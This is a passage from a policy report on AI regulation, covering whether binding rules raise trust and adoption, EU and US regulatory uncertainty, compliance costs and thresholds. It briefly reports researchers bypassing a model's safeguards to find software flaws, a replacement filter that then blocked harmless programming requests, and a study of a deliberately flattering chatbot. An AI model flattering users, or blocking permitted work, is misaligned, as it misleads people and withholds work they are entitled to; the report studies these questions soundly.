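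Comparing different practices within the same company would work better. Researchers could take the 65 criteria of Stelling and colleagues, mark the ones that SB 53 or the European code requires, and score every framework before and after the requirements took effect. Suppose a developer's score rose by 10 points on the required practices and by 4 on the others. An accident or bad publicity would probably raise both scores, so the 6-point difference would be a rough estimate of the law's effect. The estimate would be too high if the company had neglected other safety work to meet the legal requirements, or if lawmakers had required what developers were already planning to do.

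From January 2027, New York's law will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which will allow another test. Researchers could ask developers when they discovered and reported each incident in 2026 and 2027, including incidents too minor for the law to cover. If the reporting delay shrinks from months to days only for serious incidents, the legal deadline is the likely reason. If it shrinks equally for serious and minor incidents, embarrassment over cases like the Medicare breach may have had more effect.

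## Whether binding rules make people trust and use AI

Lehane, Beier and MacCarthy all argue that law can build the trust AI needs. If that trust brings in customers, it offsets some of developers' compliance costs. This argument holds only if a rule makes AI systems safer and people learn of the rule, believe that someone enforces it, trust AI more as a result, and then use or buy more of it.

Some people drop out at each link. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* suggests how many drop out at the second, knowing about the law. If 280 of every 1,000 customers know of a law, half of them believe someone enforces it, half of those trust AI more, and one in five of those buys more, then the law leads 14 customers in 1,000 to buy more.

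Not everyone needs to know the law, because a hospital's purchasing department can know it on behalf of thousands of patients. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification on top of a legal minimum, uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that buyers may not care. It proposes making certificates part of purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. A hospital might then buy more AI because its insurer accepts the certificate, regardless of how its doctors feel about the technology.

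### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how bad products can drive out good ones. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car. Suppose hospitals want AI systems that summarise patients' records. Half the products are good, and each is worth $1,000 a month to a hospital and costs $700 to supply. The other half are bad, and each is worth $200 and costs $100. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $600. Sellers of good products would lose $100 on each sale, so they leave the market. Hospitals then realise that only bad products remain and offer no more than $200.

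A credible check can bring the good products back. If it costs $50 and only good products pass, their sellers can charge up to $1,000 against costs of $750. The check can still work if it makes some mistakes. If a third of the bad products also pass, three quarters of certified products are good and hospitals will pay up to $800, which still covers the good sellers' costs. If half of the bad products pass, hospitals will pay only $733, which doesn't cover those costs, and the sellers of good products leave again.

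Free trials, warranties and reputation can also help buyers judge whether an AI product is good, and anyone can see within minutes whether a chatbot writes well. The argument that binding rules increase trust and use is stronger for qualities buyers can't see, such as how well a developer protects patients' data. It is weakest for catastrophic risk, the main subject of the American state laws, because most of the victims would be people the buyer doesn't know.

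*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers behave in such a market. 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, which showed high scores for every good system but also for a third of the lemons.

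When six of the ten systems were lemons, one picked at random would be right 45% of the time, and one picked from the six with high scores would be right 65% of the time. The researchers expected a person working alone to be right 55% of the time. People with labels used AI about as often as people without them, even though the labels gave them reason to use it more. But they chose better systems and got about 0.8 more answers right out of ten.

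When nine of the ten AI systems were low-quality, participants whose fuller labels let them identify the good one with certainty used AI more than participants without labels. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions to a system that was right nine times in ten. The experiment fixed prices and kept every seller in the market, so it could not show whether labels stop good products from being driven out.

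### What drug approval did for medicines

Medicines are the best precedent for the claim that a binding rule can enlarge a market. Since 1938, American law has required companies to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 it has also required evidence that the drug works. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the agency's power rests on its reputation among doctors, companies, politicians and patients. His essay *Confidence Games* argues that such regulation can help create markets. Doctors who expect the agency to reject bad drugs will prescribe a new one more readily.

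Medicines before 1962 fit Akerlof's account of buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones. When the FDA reviewed products introduced between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years without realizing they were ineffective.

It is harder to show that approval increased sales, because medicine also improved for other reasons and more people had insurance to pay for it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that new drugs had arrived at less than half the earlier rate since the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Dietary supplements are also hard to reconcile with Carpenter's argument, since American companies can sell most of them without approval and more than half of American adults take them.

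The FDA also has powers that most AI regulators lack. It can refuse to approve a drug, and it judges the results of clinical trials that measure whether patients recover. In its best-known refusal, in the early 1960s, its reviewer Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. People could see that the agency had protected them. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to hold back a model, so it is unlikely to give the public a similar example of protection. Anthropic's proposal to let government block a release would come closer to doing so.

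### Why a regulator would bother to enforce

It takes money and effort for a regulator to earn a good reputation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models when a regulator would find this worthwhile. In the model, users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to pay for safety, and regulators choose whether to pay for enforcement. Members of each group tend to copy its most successful members.

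In one numerical example, each adoption brings 4 to the developer and 4 to the regulator, whose funding depends on people using AI. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and a penalty for unsafe work costs it 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes someone.

| What users do | What the developer does | Regulator's payoff if it enforces | Regulator's payoff if it does not |
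|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt regardless of the regulator | Safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| Adopt regardless of the regulator | Unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Adopt only if the regulator has a good record | Safe | 3.5 | 0 |
| Adopt only if the regulator has a good record | Unsafe | 3 | 0 |

If users adopt AI regardless, the regulator always does better by not enforcing, however large the developer's penalty. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users keep using AI if an unsafe system is still of some use to them, and stop if it does them more harm than good.

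A government could reward the regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. This works at first, but once developers comply, the regulator has nobody left to catch and stops enforcing, so unsafe development returns. In some of the simulations, this cycle never ended.

Users can break the cycle by adopting AI only when its regulator has a good record. Enforcement then earns the regulator 3.5 instead of nothing, and the developer works safely because that earns it 3.5, compared with 2.5 for cutting corners. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses money by enforcing the rules, and cautious users adopt no AI, even systems that would have been worth having. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for expertise in evaluating AI.

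A legislature usually sets a real agency's budget without tying it to how many people use AI. The regulator in the model is more like the industry-funded body Google has proposed, although confidential audit reports would make it hard for users to recognise good enforcement.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play developers, users and regulators. In single-round games, users' insistence on a good regulator encouraged safe development among GPT-4o players but led to low trust among Mistral Large players. These results are a poor guide to human behaviour, but they show that users' caution does not always help.

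### When trust means checking less

Someone who trusts an AI system usually checks its work less often. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust this way in a model where users deal with the same developer repeatedly and each check takes effort. Some users check every time, some never check, and others check the first few times and then only occasionally.

In one example, a user and a developer deal with each other ten times. Each use of a safe system is worth 4 to each of them, not counting the 0.5 the developer spends on safety. The user loses 0.8 with each use of an unsafe system, while the developer saves the 0.5 and pays a fine of only 0.1.

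A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from every user. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from a user who does, because that user leaves after the first round. Safety is therefore more profitable as long as more than about 11% of users check, so a fairly small group of careful users can protect the rest.

Each user would rather leave the checking to others, though. If each check takes 0.5 off a user's payoff, a user who always checks a safe developer gains 3.5 per round, one who checks about half the time gains 3.76, and one who never checks gains 4. As more people stop checking, developers can profit from cutting safety, and the users who never check bear the losses. In simulations with the 0.1 fine, developers stayed safe when the deduction for checking was small. When it was 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternated, and when it was 1, developers became unsafe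 and users eventually gave up on AI.

An expected fine above 0.5 would give developers enough reason to choose safety even if nobody checked. A law with weak penalties can do harm if people overestimate it, because they may stop checking before it gives developers enough reason to be careful. Publishing independent audits helps by making it easier for everyone to check.

### What people say about AI rules

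Most surveys measure whether people want AI rules, not whether rules would change their trust. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was well above the midpoint in every country.

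Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals, and those that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too small in China to rule out chance. People who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not, so demand for rules does not simply reflect distrust that a law could reduce.

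Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 kinds of AI system. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, they report that respondents saw all 48 as moderately risky and wanted them regulated, but not banned outright.

A few surveys address the claim about trust more directly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2024 survey in Portugal that found transparency and strong regulation to be the most important factors in building trust in government AI. Such answers show what people think would increase their trust, which may differ from what actually increases it.

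Americans' behaviour differs from their opinions. Austin cites a poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Yet more than a billion people worldwide use AI, and most started before any binding rule for frontier models took effect.

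Someone can sensibly use a chatbot to help with a letter and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or elections. Giving up the chatbot would not protect either, but a law might. The public therefore has a good reason to want rules, but developers have little reason to expect extra sales from them. Rules could have more effect on uses that people still avoid, such as letting an AI agent manage their savings.

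### What certificates change

Researchers have tested certificates and labels much more often than laws. The results are only indirect evidence about binding AI rules, because a private organisation can issue a certificate without legal backing.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applicants. Some saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. Everyone then rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" on a seven-point scale. The label raised intention to use such systems by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second.

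The third experiment added everyday uses such as music recommendations and used a sample representative of the British population. The effect shrank to about 0.55 points. People in the comparison group read that their system "has not received a certification label", so part of the gap may reflect suspicion of uncertified AI. After seeing a certified system, people trusted an uncertified one less. Small companies could therefore lose customers under a law that exempted them from certification.

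All three experiments measured intentions, whereas *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to a decision. Its 520 participants, recruited in Germany, imagined inheriting €100,000 and chose how much of it an adviser should invest. Some read that the AI adviser was certified by TÜV, the German inspection organisation known for testing cars, while others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly.

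| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI with a TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance, and news of a gain or loss affected trust much more than either assurance did. Yet in an earlier survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used such systems called certification very important in choosing an adviser. The descriptions that participants read were unusually candid, however. They included a warning, which few companies would put in an advertisement, that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly.

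The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect that would matter commercially. People invested 8% more with the mathematically proven adviser than with the one with no assurance. If a law raised sales by only 1% for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the extra $200 million would probably pay for its audits many times over.

Previous trust may explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for those at either extreme. People may also say that a label has changed their minds when it has hardly changed their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. The two more explicit warnings slightly lowered their trust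 in its morality, by about 0.17 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

### False reassurance

Certification can leave users worse off if it increases their trust by more than it increases safety. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its summaries and users check half the summaries, so they miss mistakes in 5%. Certification then reduces the error rate to 8%, but users are so reassured that they check only a tenth of the summaries. They now miss mistakes in 7.2%.

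People also misread what a certificate covers. Tausch and colleagues cite a study of WebTrust, an early seal that covered online shops' business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. In Tausch and colleagues' own experiment, people who read about the mathematical proof felt they understood the adviser better (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.95), although what they read explained little about how the system worked.

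Voluntary certificates may attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without a certificate. The issuer checked little, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A binding rule prevents this self-selection because every company it covers must be assessed. But it does not make the assessment stricter, and an official seal based on a weak assessment could mislead more people than a private one.

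### A test with real customers

A cloud company that sells several developers' models could run a much better experiment once Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028. It could randomly divide business customers into three groups. The first would see the usual product page. The second would also see a notice that the law requires a yearly independent audit and sets a fine for violations. The third would see the page, the notice and a plain summary of the auditor's findings, including any failures.

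The researchers should measure each customer's total spending on AI over the following year, not just sales of one model. A certificate that takes customers from a rival helps its owner, but the industry gains nothing once every developer has one. The researchers should also record which tasks customers hand over to AI, how often staff check the results and how many mistakes get through. If 10% of customers normally buy, the experiment would need about 15,000 customers in each group to reliably detect a rise to 11%, which only a large seller could manage.

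The third group would show whether customers trust better models more. If they spend more on models with good audits and less on those with bad ones, the rule has the effect Akerlof's argument requires. If the notice raises sales of both equally while staff check less, it is falsely reassuring customers. The researchers could repeat the experiment after the first fine, when customers who had doubted that anyone enforced the law would have a reason to change their minds. A further rise in spending would show how much that doubt had cost developers.

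## Whether rules bring predictability, and who bears their cost

Complying with a rule could bring a developer extra sales, and supporters say rules will also bring predictability. A developer can plan around a rule if it knows what the rule requires, when it takes effect and who will check compliance, and trusts that none of this will change suddenly.

| Regime | Are the duties clear? | Has the start date held? | Who enforces it? |
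|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Partly; a voluntary code fills in broad duties | Yes | European AI Office |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Partly; most technical standards are missing | No | Mainly national authorities |
| State laws on frontier models | Mostly; developers write their own frameworks | Yes, so far | State attorneys general, while Washington tries to override some state AI laws |
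| US export order of June 2026 | No | It took effect at once | Commerce Department |

### Why a strict rule can be easier to live with

Suppose a strict rule requires a testing system that costs $12 million and lasts four years. A looser rule requires one that costs $5 million, but officials revise the rule every year and the developer has to build a new system each time. Over four years, the looser rule costs the developer $20 million.

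Vague rules can also delay investment. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on a project that would bring in $130 million before compliance costs. If compliance will certainly cost $20 million, the developer earns $10 million and goes ahead. Now suppose the law is so vague that compliance might cost nothing or $36 million, with equal probability. The average cost falls to $18 million, so starting at once would earn an average of $12 million. But if the developer waits a year for a court to interpret the law, it can drop the project if compliance turns out to cost $36 million. It then earns $30 million half the time, an average of $15 million, or $13.5 million if the delay reduces profit by a tenth. The developer therefore waits, and does better on average than under the clear rule, but its customers get the product a year late half the time and otherwise never get it.

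Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that when uncertainty about American policy rose, companies that depended more on government spending invested less and hired fewer people than others. The study covers policy in general, and AI companies racing each other may be less willing to wait.

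### Europe's moving deadline

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said it would "prevent legal uncertainty" (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)).

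One reason for the delay was that companies had no official standards to follow. A system that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

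The Commission wanted the rules to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Business groups disagreed about which kind of certainty they needed. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to link the dates to the standards, like the Commission, while the technology trade association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. Legislators chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A company now knows when it must comply but may not learn exactly how until shortly before. If most standards are still missing in late 2027, it will have good reason to expect another postponement. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues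 that Brussels only gave itself more time.

Postponement also rewards companies that ignored the original deadline. Suppose two rivals each need to spend €300,000 on compliance. One spent the money by July 2026, while the other did nothing and can now keep its €300,000 for another year or more. The first company then has less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

Frontier developers have had a steadier timetable. Their main duties and the Commission's power to fine them began on schedule, though the omnibus gave some generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated. But the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to its Code of Practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption as standards would.

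### The dispute over state laws

American developers can read what state laws require, but they do not know how long those laws will last. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are void where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far has been a statute.

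A legal threat can change a law before any court rules on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, with no ruling yet, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. A privacy group complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Companies that had prepared for those requirements had done some work that was no longer needed.

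Congress could settle the matter, but its plans keep changing. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which bases developers' duties on their size and which one sponsor said would give them "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would stop states from adding new substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By mid-September, neither it nor any of the other AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

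Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed in November to let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her proposal now matters more. Her proposal would protect the public better if the federal standard turned out to be weak, but give developers less certainty. A state could require two audits a year instead of one, and courts might have to decide whether a law with faster incident reports but weaker audits was "more protective".

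The cost of overlapping laws may be smaller than the dispute suggests. *SCITUS* (2026) estimates that 15 Canadian organisations, most of them public bodies, spent 192 to 256 hours on each AI system of medium complexity to comply separately with the rules of about four jurisdictions. Those without their own experts spent up to $75,000 on outside ones. But 60% to 70% of the content in the organisations' separate sets of documents was the same. The paper promotes a unified framework, so it may emphasise the burden. Even these figures would be trivial for OpenAI.

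A developer can often save work by following the strictest rule everywhere. If it reports every serious incident by New York's deadline, for example, it also meets California's longer one. This doesn't work if one state orders a company to publish something that another state orders it to keep secret. A national law would be most useful to developers in such cases.

### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, meant for selected security partners. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing both models. It required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality on short notice, so it shut off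 both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and said they could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell why Fable 5 was too dangerous and the others were not.

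The legal basis was also new. Under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software had not counted as an export, and companies had relied on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

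On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to major new models, staff for joint research and substantial computing power (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). No law required any of this. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of another shutdown could create uncertainty about the company's plans to sell shares.

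Anthropic has not disclosed what the 18 days cost it. If it lost only $1 million in sales a day, the order cost it 18 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

Anthropic responded by repeating that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The episode supports that view, but a new statute would not be enough if the Commerce Department could still use its older powers in the same way. To give developers predictability, Congress would also have to say when officials may use export controls against a model that has passed its safety review. Officials would still need some discretion, because a dangerous flaw might require a response within hours. The law could allow emergency orders that expire after, for example, ten days unless officials give their evidence to a judge.

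### Estimates of compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act range from about €10,000 to €400,000, largely because they count different work. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000, but Niestadt reports that the Commission now thinks several of its original estimates could be too low. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites Laurer and colleagues' estimate of up to 17% of a system's total cost and Koh and colleagues' estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

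The 17% comes from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. They assumed a system that cost €170,000 to build and a company that was not already doing any of the required work, and calculated that compliance would add about €29,000. Many companies already test their products and keep records, so they would pay less. A company with no quality management system would pay more. The study estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain, or roughly €400,000 for the most expensive setup and one year's maintenance.

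These figures don't measure what the Act costs a frontier developer, because they cover high-risk systems and the Commission made its estimate before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. Evidence on actual spending is limited. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey of only 15 people, 47% reported spending less than ten hours a month on compliance with laws such as the AI Act, though those who gave a forecast expected this to rise.

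The Commission estimates that the omnibus amendments will save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that comes from dropping a duty to train staff on AI, and €68 million to €204 million comes from the postponement. The saving from the postponement is mostly temporary, since companies will still have to do the work by the new dates.

Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of SB 53's compliance costs. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has come closest, by prompting several language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours they would need. For an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, he got about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or $214,000 to $562,000 at $200 an hour. Rinehart (2025) used language models again for AB 1018, a much broader California bill on automated decisions, and estimated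 costs of $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. AEI calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", and a chatbot's answers can't establish what a regulator will demand.

Even if Rinehart's figures are ten times too low, SB 53's paperwork would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue less than 0.03% of that revenue. Safety work can cost far more. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, so a law that required similar monitoring for $1 billion worth of computing a year would add $200 million.

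### Lessons from the GDPR

The best evidence on how a large technology law affects companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It took effect in May 2018, after two years' notice, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American trend, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison may exaggerate the damage, because an investor who moved money from the EU to the United States would lower the European figure and raise the American one. It also covered only the first few months after the law took effect.

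In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that users lost about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. Because the store is global, the researchers had no comparable group of apps outside GDPR's reach, so other changes in 2018 may explain part of the fall.

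The EU's General Data Protection Regulation increased large suppliers' market share relative to small ones, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of the year, but the law's effect lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. One plausible explanation is that websites prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come.

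Profits followed a similar pattern. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, compared companies in many countries by how much their industries sold to Europeans. Profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the European market and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were hardly affected.

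The mass exit of small apps under the GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of laws on frontier models. The GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, including a student with a free game, whereas SB 53's main duties reach a handful of large companies. The EU's high-risk AI rules are more like the GDPR because they cover many small businesses. Websites dropped small suppliers under the GDPR, though the law did not require it, because they feared being responsible for the suppliers' mistakes. A hospital might choose OpenAI over a start-up for the same reason, even if the law exempts the start-up. The GDPR took effect on schedule, but that did not protect small companies from duties they found expensive or hard to interpret.

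### Thresholds and small developers

Suppose a law's audits, reports and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year. A start-up with a yearly budget of $100 million would spend 5% of it on compliance, while a leading developer with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. A threshold can exempt the start-up, but only if it is based on a measure that distinguishes the start-up from the leading developer.

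| Developer | No threshold | Threshold based on a model's computing power | Threshold based on $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $100 million budget, one very large model | 5% | 5% | Nothing |
| Challenger, $900 million budget, several very large models | 0.6% | 0.6% | Nothing |
| Leader, $10 billion budget, efficient models just below the computing threshold | 0.05% | Nothing | 0.05% |

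The last column follows *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), in which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law cover large developers as companies, not particular models. They suggested identifying these companies by their yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as one possible threshold. They argued that training computation is a poor measure of danger, partly because developers increasingly improve models in other ways. Many risks also come from how a company works, such as how well it guards its models against theft or what it does with them before release.

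Later events have strengthened their argument. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's computing threshold, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, which a law about released models might not cover.

An entity threshold would entirely exempt a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a leading developer's model. Legislators could close this gap with a second, lighter set of duties for any model with a proven dangerous ability. Companies might also move research into separate firms to stay below the threshold. SB 53 guards against this by combining the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, as McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year (Clifford Chance, 2025), which gives a growing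 company some warning before the full duties begin.

Duties that all begin at one size can discourage companies from growing past it. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusual number of French companies just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour laws begin to apply. AI developers seem less likely to limit their growth. If crossing SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold cost a developer $5 million a year, and the developer kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, another $25 million in sales would cover the cost. A fast-growing company could earn that in weeks. Legislators could still phase in the duties, for example by requiring a published framework at $250 million in revenue and an audit at $1 billion.

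### How investors and managers respond

Share prices are a quick measure of what investors expect a rule to cost. The most useful test so far came in March 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin and colleagues compared Italian companies with high and low exposure to generative AI. The value of the highly exposed companies fell by about 9% relative to the others during the ban. These companies were mostly users of AI, so the study suggests that a sudden restriction on a developer can be expensive for its customers. It provides little evidence about the cost of an ordinary safety law, which leaves the product on sale.

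An event study would probably miss the effect of such a law on a leading developer. Suppose a law costs Anthropic $50 million a year forever. Investors who discount future costs at 10% a year would value that cost at $500 million, about 0.05% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May. Share prices often move about 2% in a day for other reasons. Investors also learn about a bill gradually as it moves through a legislature, so its whole effect would seldom appear on a single day.

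In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen and colleagues gave information about possible AI rules to randomly selected groups among more than a thousand American managers. Those who read about regulation said they would use AI in fewer parts of their business, spend more on AI strategy, and spend less on training staff and buying AI products. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, has since agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The experiment measured intentions, and it took place three years before ChatGPT, when few managers had used such systems. Still, the results give reason to doubt that rules will increase sales, since reading about them made these managers more cautious.

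### What users pay

Rules can raise prices for users, delay releases or keep products from reaching them at all. Paperwork should add very little to the price of popular models. If a developer spread $5 million over 50 million paying subscribers, each would pay ten cents more a year. To recover the same amount, a specialist with 1,000 hospital customers would have to charge each of them $5,000. Duties that add to the cost of every request, such as constant monitoring, are more likely to raise prices, though OpenAI said it would absorb the cost of its own monitoring system.

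Withheld products have been more visible, especially in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release a new image-capable model in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. That dispute was about how the GDPR applied to training data, not about the AI Act. A company can exaggerate such complaints to pressure regulators, but Meta gave up potential users by leaving the EU out.

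Short interruptions can also harm users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe after Italy lost access to ChatGPT. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people turned to tools that hide a user's location. Users of Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's other models while it was unavailable in June. But after it returned, the new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming, so the government's intervention continued to disrupt some users' work.

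### Measuring the net effect on developers

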